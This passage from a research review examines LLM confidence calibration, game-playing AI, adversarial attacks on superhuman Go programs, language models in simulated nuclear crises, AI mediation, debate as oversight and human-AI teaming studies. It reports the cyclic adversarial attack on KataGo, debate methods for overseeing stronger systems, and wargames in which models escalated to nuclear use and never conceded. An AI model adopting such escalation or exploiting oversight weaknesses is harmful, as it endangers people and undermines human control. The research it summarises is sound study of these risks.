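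Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. The models' reported confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were right. They were most overconfident on hard questions and tended to be underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s.

The LifeEval test varies only the difficulty. A model receives a person's sex and current age and estimates their age at death. It then gives the probability that its estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from official life tables. For the one-year range, the models gave an average probability of 34.2%, but the real figure was 9.6%.

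The models differed greatly in how well they lowered their confidence on harder questions. For Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model, overconfidence rose by about 10 percentage points for every 10-point increase in difficulty, so its confidence hardly changed. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, overconfidence rose by only about half a point. Across LifeEval, the five reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence and 54.2% accuracy, while the six chat models averaged 66.5% confidence and 52.8% accuracy. Newer models have since succeeded all 11. These questions were hard in a way the models could recognise, but an unfamiliar situation may look easy.

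Studies of shift itself have found that calibration can be improved but does not reliably carry over:

- *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) identifies overconfidence as the main failure when a language model faces data unlike its training data.
- In *CALIBER* (2026), researchers trained a model on mathematics problems to report its confidence better. The improvement carried over to science and trivia questions, but gaps between confidence and accuracy remained.
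- *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) tests image classifiers at increasing levels of shift, and its method had a lower calibration error than most rivals at every level.

In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one version of a method for calibrating a model's confidence worked well on data like those used to set it up. On a different kind of mathematics problem, it did worse than the model's raw probabilities, which it was meant to improve. Another version held up better and, when the language changed, had an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the raw probabilities. Engineers who chose between the two versions by their results on familiar data might well have picked the wrong one. According to the paper, the method also loses its statistical guarantee when the data shift between calibration and use. The same is true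 of the robot that asks which bowl to use.

Researchers can measure these errors because they chose the shift and knew the right answers. They cannot do so for a change nobody has thought of. Ordinary benchmarks help little because they do not adequately measure calibration or performance under shift, according to the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026).

### What "alone" means

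Lawless's claim is true of any change that leaves no trace in what the machine observes, but the same argument applies to human observers. A radiologist who moved from the clinic to the screening programme and still read scans with 90% sensitivity and specificity would also be right in only 32% of her positive findings. If the rules for treatment changed and nobody told her, she too would have to wait for outcomes to find out.

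In practice she would often do better than the detector, because she knows that she has changed jobs, reads journals and can telephone a colleague. Many machines in use today lack these advantages, which consist mainly of access to information. Engineers can give the detector details of where it is being used, new guidance and the results of follow-up examinations. Petrov could take into account that ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and a program connected to the same radar could have done so too.

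A human partner therefore helps a machine detect a change if she has evidence that the machine lacks or interprets the shared evidence better. A supervisor who looks at the same screen and receives no outcomes may do neither. "Machine learning alone" cannot detect every change of context if "alone" means without outcomes, outside information or the chance to investigate. If it means only without a person, neither the theorems nor the tests support that limit. The speed at which evidence arrives then matters a great deal, because a car approaching a pedestrian has no time to gather more, whereas a screening programme can wait for its next 100 patients.

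## Can a learned machine handle conflict?

A screening programme can safely wait for its next 100 patients because none of them is trying to mislead it. An opponent may be trying to mislead, and people who disagree about what is right may still disagree once they have all the evidence. Lawless holds that neither people nor machines can work out a disputed situation alone, but there are different kinds of dispute. Two poker players have directly opposed interests but agree on the rules. Two nuclear powers compete, but both lose if they end up in all-out war. A family and a hospital may disagree about a patient because they value different things. Skill may be enough to win at poker, but a decision about the patient also needs *legitimacy*, meaning that the people it affects have reason to accept it even if they would have chosen otherwise.

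### Bluffing and hidden information

In poker, players can't see one another's cards, but a player who bets only on good cards soon reveals them by betting. In an invented game, the pot starts with 2 chips, and Mia draws a high or a low card with equal probability. Leo can't see it. If Mia doesn't bet, she shows the card and wins the pot only if it is high. If she bets 2 chips, Leo can fold, which gives her the pot, or call by adding 2 chips. If he calls, she wins all the chips with a high card and loses her bet with a low one. Mia always bets on a high card. The table shows her average gain per hand, in chips.

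| How often Mia bets on a low card | Leo always folds | Leo always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 2 |
| Half the time | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Always | 2 | 1 |

If Leo learns her habit, he will choose the column that is worse for her. She then makes 1 chip per hand if she always or never bluffs, but 1.5 if she bluffs at random half the time. Leo's best reply is to call half the time. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a *Nash equilibrium*, because neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. When one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent, even one who knows it. A rational model can therefore handle this form of conflict, which counts against the claim that such models fail wherever interests clash.

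Real games are far too large to fit in a table, so programs approach an equilibrium through *self-play*, in which they play many games against copies of themselves and shift towards the choices that did better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) lists poker among the games in which learning programs have outplayed people.

Much more is hidden in the board game Stratego, because both players arrange their pieces in secret and there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, a program that learned to play at the level of human experts without searching ahead. Simple self-play can cycle through strategies without settling, as it would in rock-paper-scissors, where each change of strategy prompts another. DeepNash's training reduced this cycling by penalising departures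 from a reference strategy until play settled, then using the settled strategy as the next reference. The program ranked third among players on the Gravon games site, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

Newer systems are stronger and cheaper. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) presents Ataraxos, which combines self-play with search during the game. The same techniques produced the first superhuman program for Barrage Stratego, a shorter variant, and also worked in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for an online war game in which players see only part of the map. Its only training feedback was whether it had won or lost. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two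 strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

These programs play without human help, but people supplied the rules and the definition of winning. They could also practise as often as their developers liked. Few conflicts outside games offer either advantage.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Only an exact equilibrium carries the guarantee, and self-play may end some way from one. The possible loss is called *exploitability*. If v is the result that an equilibrium strategy guarantees, and u(π, σ) is what strategy π earns against opponent σ, then

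exploitability of π = v − (the lowest u(π, σ) that any opponent σ can force).

If Mia never bluffs, hers is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 chips per hand. Nobody can calculate this for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, but researchers can train an opponent and see how much it wins.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversaries trained in games against a fixed copy of KataGo, using KataGo's own network to predict the replies to their moves. One adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers blocked that trick, a new adversary learned to lure KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. This *cyclic* attack won 95.7% of games when KataGo's search made 4,096 evaluations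 per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate that it is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million evaluations per move, KataGo still lost 72% of games.

The adversary plays Go badly, and amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo by exploiting positions it has found that KataGo misjudges, and training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Human experts learned the same method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Such an opponent deliberately creates a distribution shift by steering the game towards situations missing from the program's training.

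KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others.

| Defence | Against attacks it had trained on | Against a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Start some practice games from positions typical of the cyclic attack | Never lost to the original adversary | Lost 91% of games to an adversary with a different trick; a later version lost 56% to a larger cyclic attack, even with 65,536 evaluations per move |
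| Train the program and an adversary against each other in turn, for nine rounds | Lost a few per cent of games | Lost 81% of games to an adversary that had used under 5% as much computation |
| Use a different type of neural network | – | Cyclic attacks still beat it |

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that meets only opponents that play like it may never have to learn to judge a ring-shaped group, which amateurs learn easily. They did find some progress, since the defended programs were harder to beat when they searched further. But a good record against people doesn't measure how a program would fare against an opponent trained to beat it.

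A machine can therefore act alone in this kind of conflict and will usually do better than any person. People may still help, because someone who would lose every game to KataGo can see that the ring is in danger. But to supervise it usefully, she would have to tell that blunder apart from the many strong moves that also look odd to her. Legitimacy is hardly an issue, because both players accepted the rules before playing.

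### Rivals who also need each other

The equilibrium guarantee no longer holds when rivals share some interests. Suppose two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. If one waits, the driver who goes first gains 2 and the other gains 1. If both wait, neither gains anything, and if both drive on, each loses 10. In one equilibrium the northbound car goes first, and in another the southbound car does. A program that practises against copies of itself may settle on the first, which works until it meets people used to the second. It has to find out what the others expect, or negotiate with them.

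Diplomacy is a seven-player board game built around negotiation. The players talk in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing obliges them to keep their promises. Lamparth and colleagues recount that a program reached human-level play in 2022 by combining a language model with reinforcement learning. The program was Meta's Cicero. Payne (2026) notes in *AI Arms and Influence* that programs had already surpassed people in a version of the game without communication. Cicero is good evidence that a machine can bargain with people whose interests partly conflict with its own. But all the players had accepted deception as part of the game, and the score was never in dispute.

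### Language models in simulated crises

General-purpose language models can play a national leader without training for the role, and researchers have put them in simulated crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) found that all five models it tested escalated, in rare cases to the use of nuclear weapons.

To compare models with people, Lamparth and colleagues asked 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise a US president during a fictional confrontation with China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same situation. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts this closely on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9. Not all the differences made the models more aggressive, since they were also more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless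 fired upon.

Other results suggest that the models simulated people poorly. Lamparth and colleagues found that describing the team members as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, and the simulated advisers hardly argued. GPT-3.5 also fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation. That may be because protecting American lives ranked above avoiding escalation. Newer models have since replaced all three that were tested.

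Payne's study is the most detailed recent one. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, and their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

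At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some concession. When one side took a nuclear-level action, which could be a threat or a show of force, the other backed down only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of the eight with a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline but rarely in the open-ended ones. Its opponents had come to predict restraint and failed to predict the change. Tests using only open-ended games would have made GPT-5.2 seem far more cautious than it was. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario, and that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding.

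The rules of the game explain some of the escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Conceding meant losing territory, so a model that never conceded may simply have responded correctly to the incentives. An accident rule also randomly raised some nuclear-level actions by one to three steps. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action that the accident rule raised to strategic nuclear war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that both of those games ended at once, so nobody had a chance to respond to the accident.

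Payne's tournament had no human players, so it can't establish whether people would have escalated less under the same rules. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that such games provide data about language models, not human decisions. They also offer the models' training data as a plausible reason for the escalation. Published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. The doubts that officials express in private seldom become training data.

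AI players do not always escalate. In League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (War on the Rocks, 2026), AI players set their own aims in a border dispute between nuclear powers and avoided war. They avoided it again after the designers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons.

A model's choice can depend on the language in which it reasons. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a defenceless rival. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of 30 runs in English and in none in Japanese. Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese, where it often raised moral costs that the prompt had not mentioned. Five of the other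 models launched in nearly every condition. The test was artificial because each model made a single decision in what the prompt called an academic game, the country's leaders expected it to win, and launching guaranteed victory at no risk. Even so, a model's advice on a nuclear strike shouldn't depend on the language it reasons in.

In *Position*, Matlin (2026) concludes that wargames with language models should not inform policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit. One danger is that the same kind of model may both play the actors and decide the results of their actions, so its assumptions become facts in the simulation.

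These studies support only a limited role for machines in a real crisis. Machines can generate options and play the adversary for human planners, as Panda and Reddie recommend. People have to decide what the country is trying to achieve and how much it would sacrifice to achieve it. A better model might predict an enemy's reply more accurately than a cabinet, but this would not give it the authority to risk one city to protect another.

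### When people disagree about values

In an assistance game, a machine learns what one person wants. With several people, it could learn everyone's preferences perfectly and still have no basis for choosing between them. Suppose 100 residents are deciding what to build on an empty plot.

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Playground | Football pitch | Garden |
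| 35 | Garden | Football pitch | Playground |
| 25 | Football pitch | Garden | Playground |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the residents get a playground. If the two leading options go to a second round, the pitch drops out, its supporters switch to the garden, and the garden beats the playground 60–40. If the winner has to beat each of the others in a separate vote, the pitch wins, beating the playground 60–40 and the garden 65–35. All three methods are reasonable and use the same complete data.

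Another year of interviews would make the numbers more reliable but would not show which method is right. The machine could ask the residents which method they prefer, but they might disagree about that too, and it would need a method for counting those answers. The data also do not determine whether people from the next street should have a vote, or whether a majority may build over a minority's burial ground. More data can help where a dispute rests on a mistake of fact, for instance if the garden's supporters wrongly believe that a pitch would flood their cellars.

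People have no formula for resolving conflict either, so they use procedures such as elections and courts. Those who lose a decision can often accept these procedures because they had a hearing and may win next time. A machine can work within such a procedure, and mediation is the best-tested example.

Tessler and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with 5,734 participants in Britain for *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Small groups discussed divisive subjects such as Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage. Each participant wrote an opinion. A language model called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, then wrote a statement that the whole group might endorse. The participants criticised the statement, and the model revised it in response. Tessler and colleagues had used people's responses to train the model to maximise the group's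 approval.

In Tessler and colleagues' experiments, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The groups were also less divided afterwards, which did not happen when participants merely shared opinions. This is strong evidence of skill because the sample was large and the machine was compared with humans.

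However, the researchers measured endorsement of a statement and change in people's views. A group might unanimously endorse "the minimum wage should be fair to workers and affordable for small firms" without agreeing on a figure, and optimizing a system for approval somewhat favors sentences like that. The participants also had little at stake, since their discussions did not set the wage. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* observes that, despite much speculation, researchers have done relatively little to test how well language models support deliberation.

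*Computation and Deliberation*, on the Communications of the ACM blog, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. People who work out a compromise face to face may come to trust each other and then keep to the compromise when circumstances change. A well-worded statement from a machine might not have that effect. Even if the machine finds wording that most people like, the parties still have to decide whether to be bound by it.

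### Debate before a human judge

Conflict can also be a method for finding the truth. Lawless wants machines to argue with their human teammates, while Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that machines argue with each other. In their proposal, two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question, and a human judge who could not have answered it alone decides which made the better case. Irving and colleagues hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute.

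Debate between programs could help a judge who knows less than they do. In an invented example, two programs disagree about the total of 1,024 invoices, too many for the judge to add up. She asks both programs for the total of each half. Since their overall totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half, which she divides in the same way. After ten divisions, one invoice is left, and she can read it herself. This works because a sum divides neatly into parts, but many arguments don't. An honest debater may also fail to find the flaw in a clever opponent's case.

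Experiments with human judges have had encouraging but modest results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many already had strong opinions. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% overall after a debate between two AI systems, but fell by 1.3% after consultancy, in which a single AI system advised them. This suggests that the opposition between the debaters helped, not just the extra information.

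*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded the judges' beliefs before each debate to avoid crediting the debate with knowledge they already had. Human accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), but more than two in five judgements were still wrong. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, but the rise in accuracy there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, is no evidence of a real effect (p = 1.0).

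When weaker AI models took the judge's place in the same study, debate did not improve their accuracy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a better result, but with the judge in a different role. The judge sees a proposed answer and a critic's case, and its verdict is used to train the stronger model. Both results may be right, because a judge can provide a useful training signal over many examples without reliably correcting its own mistakes. The paper also cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which debate worked best for a given gap in ability. Every method worked less well as the overseen system became stronger, so debate may help least with the strongest systems, where people need more help.

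All these experiments need questions with known answers so that the judges can be scored, but a dispute about values has no such answer. Debaters could still expose a false claim about what a treatment would do for a patient, but whoever then decides whether to continue the treatment is exercising authority, not just detecting an error. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. That is a reason to consult such a system about the facts, but it does not oblige the family or the hospital to accept its verdict on what they should do.

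## Do people and machines together decide better than either alone?

In the experiments on COVID-19 claims, people judged more accurately after a debate between two AI systems, but AI judges did better still. The debates helped the people, yet the figures do not show that the people added anything. These are two different comparisons, and they are easy to confuse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful*, speak of *human augmentation* when a person with a machine does better than the person alone. They speak of *synergy* when the two together do better than either would alone, which is the same as complementarity. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it formally. If L is the error over a set of decisions, a team achieves complementarity when

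L_team < min(L_person, L_machine).

A hospital whose doctors must sign every diagnosis mainly needs to know whether doctors do better with the machine than without it (augmentation). If the hospital could let the machine decide alone, accuracy would be a reason to use both only if together they did better than either alone (complementarity). The claim that only teams can resolve uncertain situations also requires complementarity.

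### What it takes to beat the better member

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person is right in 80% of yes-or-no decisions and a machine in 90%, and that their errors are independent. In 100 decisions they will, on average, do as follows:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 72 | 8 |
| Person wrong | 18 | 2 |

They disagree in 26 cases. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right in 98, so there is plenty of room for improvement. But usually the person has to choose, and she is one of the two parties to the disagreement. Let a be the share of the 18 cases in which she accepts the machine's correction, and b the share of the 8 in which she gives up a correct answer because the machine disagrees. The team's accuracy, in per cent, is then

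80 + 18a − 8b.

If she never gives up a correct answer (b = 0), she must accept more than 10/18, or about 56%, of the corrections for the team to beat the machine's 90%. If she gives up half of her correct answers under challenge, she must accept more than 78%. If she can't tell good advice from bad, a and b are equal and the formula becomes 80 + 10a. The team's score then ranges from 80% if she never accepts the machine's advice to a best of 90% if she always does.

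The person and the machine also have to make different errors. If the person is wrong whenever the machine is wrong, then out of 100 cases both are right in 80, only the machine is right in 10, and neither is right in 10. Even a team that always chose the better of the two answers would score 90%, the same as the machine alone. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals* (2026), a theoretical paper, therefore uses the correlation between the two parties' errors as one of its main quantities. The 90% limit is a little too low for tasks with more than two possible answers, because discussion may lead the team to an answer that neither first proposed.

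### The experiments up to 2023

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. These experiments gave 370 comparisons. To combine results on different scales, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If doctors' scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

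| Comparison | Average g |
|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better member | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating text, images or other open-ended work | +0.19 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the machine was better alone | −0.54 |

The machines helped people, but on average the stronger of the two would have done better deciding alone. The gain for creative work is not statistically significant, because only 34 of the comparisons involved such work, but it does differ significantly from the loss for decisions. Results vary so widely that the average is a poor predictor of how any particular team will perform.

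Two tasks from one of the experiments show how much the result of teaming depends on whether the person or the machine is better at the task. In both, an AI system with 73% accuracy advised people, who made the final decision. Some of them also saw a description of how accurate the system was on that type of case. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the system, which would have done better by itself. They classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the system. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust a machine.

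The numbers fit that explanation. People who couldn't tell good advice from bad, and sided with the system in 78% of disagreements, would score 55 + 0.78 × 18 = 69% on the hotel reviews. On the birds, they would score between 73% and 81%, so the people who reached 90% must have been choosing well.

But a difference in judgement may not be necessary to explain the general pattern. Suppose a person accepts half of the machine's good corrections and gives up a tenth of her correct answers when the machine is wrong. If she is right 80% of the time and the machine 90%, as in the first example, the team scores 80 + 9 − 0.8 = 88.2%, less than the machine alone. If the accuracies are swapped and her habits stay the same, the team scores 90 + 4 − 1.8 = 92.2% and beats both. A person with the final say starts from her own accuracy, so when the machine is better, she has to make up the whole difference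 before the team can beat it.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output. Only three experiments gave the person and the machine separate parts of the task from the start, too few to support a conclusion. The analysis also left out tasks that neither could do alone, where the case for a team is strongest. The loss is therefore good evidence against the common arrangement in which a machine advises and a person decides, but weaker evidence against teams in general.

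### Generative AI

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In a follow-up in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) analyse 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative systems, such as chatbots and image generators. People with such a system did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons where researchers had also tested the AI system alone, the team did worse than its better member (g = −0.35). Leaving out the experiments with unusual results reduces this loss to g = −0.20.

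The follow-up repeats the earlier pattern with almost entirely different studies. It does not show that teams are getting worse, because the confidence intervals for the two losses overlap widely (−0.39 to −0.07 in the first analysis and −0.52 to −0.18 in the second). *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the first analysis found no overall effect among its studies from 2022 and 2023. The newer data don't support reading that result as an early sign of better teams.

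AI agents did most of the follow-up, from searching for papers to copying the numbers. Vaccaro and her co-authors checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves. A model from another developer checked a further 30 at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions about abstracts and 83% about full papers, and found no wrong averages or sample sizes. However, two models can make the same mistake. The agents also accepted only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the systems in the data are probably out of date.

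Only 54 of the 451 experiments could test for complementarity. The others compared people with AI to people without it, and that comparison can show a large benefit even when the person makes the machine's answers worse.

### Diagnosis

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial in which some physicians could use GPT-4 and others had only conventional resources. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the physicians' reasoning, but GPT-4 alone scored higher than either group. Median scores were 92% for GPT-4 alone and 76% for physicians who used it, according to epocrates, a medical news service. The physicians may have distrusted good answers, or asked narrow questions without giving the model the whole case.

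In a study of how to manage patients' care after diagnosis, doctors with a chatbot did as well as the chatbot alone, and both did better than doctors without one. Adding doctors did not measurably improve the chatbot's score, so the result does not show complementarity, in which a team does better than either member alone. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* nevertheless takes it as a sign that collaboration produced the strongest results.

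More recent comparisons mostly set models against doctors. According to epocrates' summary of a paper by Brodeur and colleagues (*Science*, April 2026), a language model reached the correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases and physicians in 50.0% to 55.3%. The model's lead was greatest when the least information was available, as in early triage. This is some evidence against the view that machines most need people under uncertainty, although the model worked only from text and could not examine anyone. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, against 15.9% for 20 internal medicine physicians on 302 of them. In another comparison Medical Economics describes, the physicians could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet, as they normally would. Newer models have since replaced o3 and may score higher. None of these figures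 measures how well a doctor and a model would do together.

There is little direct evidence on medical teams. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies up to June 2025, only two of which could be combined to estimate diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians with a model were right 1.59 times as often as clinicians without one, but the confidence interval, 0.08 to 32.74, is too wide to show whether the model helped or hurt. In the studies that also tested the model alone, the team did not always beat it. Radiology may be different. epocrates describes an article in which radiology is the only field where collaboration is still favoured, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there. That is what we would expect from the difference between strong and weak human partners in the 2024 analysis.

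### Teams with different jobs

A doctor and a diagnostic program both attempt the whole task, but in the simulated drone missions that the National Academies committee describes, each team member had a separate job. Nancy Cooke, Nathan McNeese, Mustafa Demir and colleagues gave the pilot's role to a computer program, the "synthetic teammate", and the other two roles to people. These teams did about as well on their missions overall as all-human teams with a novice pilot, but processed targets less efficiently. Teams with an experienced human pilot did better than both. The mission needs all three roles, so a team can't be compared with its better member working alone, and the useful comparison is with a different team. The program communicated poorly, so the result may be weak evidence about a partner built on a current language model.

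*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI partner with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In the summer of 2024, each participant spent a day on a real product problem from their own business unit. Some worked alone, and others worked in pairs of one person from research and one from the commercial side. About half of the individuals and pairs had a tool based on GPT-4. Experts rated the solutions without knowing who had used the tool.

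| Who worked on the problem | Quality, in standard deviations above one person without AI | Chance of a solution in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Adding a colleague to a person who already had AI hardly changed the average. The second person does seem to have led to more outstanding solutions, though this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The solutions written with AI were more than twice as long, which may have impressed the experts.

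The experiment had no GPT-4-only group, so it measures whether GPT-4 helped people (augmentation) but not whether people and GPT-4 together did better than either alone (complementarity). GPT-4 wrote more than three-quarters of the sentences in many of the solutions submitted with AI. It might have scored nearly as well without the participants, or their instructions might have raised the scores.

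In the experiment, people may have contributed by choosing among ideas. Participants proposed five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for people who had AI and 20% for a random choice. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the tool's flattery may have weakened people's judgement, or that people were less familiar with ideas written with its help. AI improved the ideas enough to outweigh the poorer choices. A company might do better still by using AI to generate ideas and then having two people choose among them without it, but the experiment did not test that combination.

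The official figures from the US Air Force's 2025 trial series, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), mostly describe the machines. In the second trial, seven teams of developers built software to help choose a weapon for an identified target. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, was about as accurate as people and generated 30 times as many options. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. One program's recommendations were valid 70% of the time before a possible correction. At that rate, 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be invalid, and a person checking all 6,000 within an hour would have 0.6 seconds for each.

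In the third trial, American, Canadian and British operators tested software that drew up longer plans, such as those for moving aircraft to other bases. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the best software produced viable plans 97% of the time, in under a minute. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. This compares the best of several programs with typical human performance, and Henley gives no score for people working with the software. One officer found some of the software's plans about 80% complete and useful as a starting point. So people may have improved plans that already counted as viable, but showing this would require a score for the finished plans.

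*Complementarity* sometimes appears clearly. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a mathematical method first recommended how much stock to order. A person could then revise the recommendation, a language model could revise it, or the model could revise it and pass the result to a person. The last arrangement scored 0.534, about 10% higher than the better of the other two (0.484), and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.0001). The experiment used three fixed sequences of demand and deliveries, so it is uncertain how far the result extends to other kinds of stock.

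### What helps

A person is most useful when she has information the machine lacks. Suppose a machine diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly, and five of the ten it gets wrong have told their doctor about a symptom that settles the diagnosis but is missing from the machine's records. If the doctor overrules the machine only in those five cases, accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, even if she is a worse diagnostician overall. But if someone adds the symptom to the records, her advantage disappears. Supporters of teams therefore need to ask whether only a person could have obtained the information or whether the machine just hasn't been given it.

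Explanations help if they make an error easy to spot. If a program recommends 500 mg of a drug and adds a fluent paragraph about the drug's benefits, the paragraph would be just as persuasive if the dose were wrong. If the program instead shows its calculation, "10 mg per kg × 50 kg", a nurse who can see that the patient is a child of about 30 kg knows that the dose should be about 300 mg. Many experiments count both as explanations, which may be why the evidence is mixed. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect of explanations. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over the person alone (p = 0.002), but Vaccaro and colleagues do not report the same for gains over the person or machine alone, whichever was better.

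They report that teams with some division of labour did better on both comparisons. These results are exploratory and come from many separate tests, with no correction for the number of tests, and studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Still, the finding makes sense, because if the machine does the parts it is better at and the person does the rest, nobody has to decide whom to believe in each case.

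Another way to avoid that decision is to collect both judgements separately and combine them by a fixed rule. If the person sees the machine's answer first, she may adopt its mistakes, which leaves fewer cases where a perfect chooser could find a right answer. But the rule needs more information than the two answers alone. If the person is right 80% of the time and the machine 90%, the machine is right in 18 of the 26 disagreements, so the best rule would always follow the machine and the person would add nothing.

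A confidence rating can change this. Suppose the machine reports high confidence in 80 of 100 cases and gets 78 of them right, and reports low confidence in the other 20 and gets 12 right, so it is still right 90% of the time overall. If the person is right in 80% of each group, following the machine when its confidence is high and the person otherwise gets 78 + 16 = 94 right. This rule is a simple, untrained form of deferral, and it has the same weakness. If the person also gets only 12 of the 20 low-confidence cases right, the total falls back to 90.

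*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested whether people make better final choices when an AI adviser's confidence is more informative. Each participant worked with an adviser that was right 66% of the time. The advisers differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. When that chance was higher, the participant and adviser together more often scored better than either did alone. In the fitted line, an increase of 0.1 in that chance went with a gain of about 2 percentage points in the pair's accuracy relative to its better member. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect of showing people the AI's confidence, but it did not sort the studies by how informative the confidence was.

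### As machines improve

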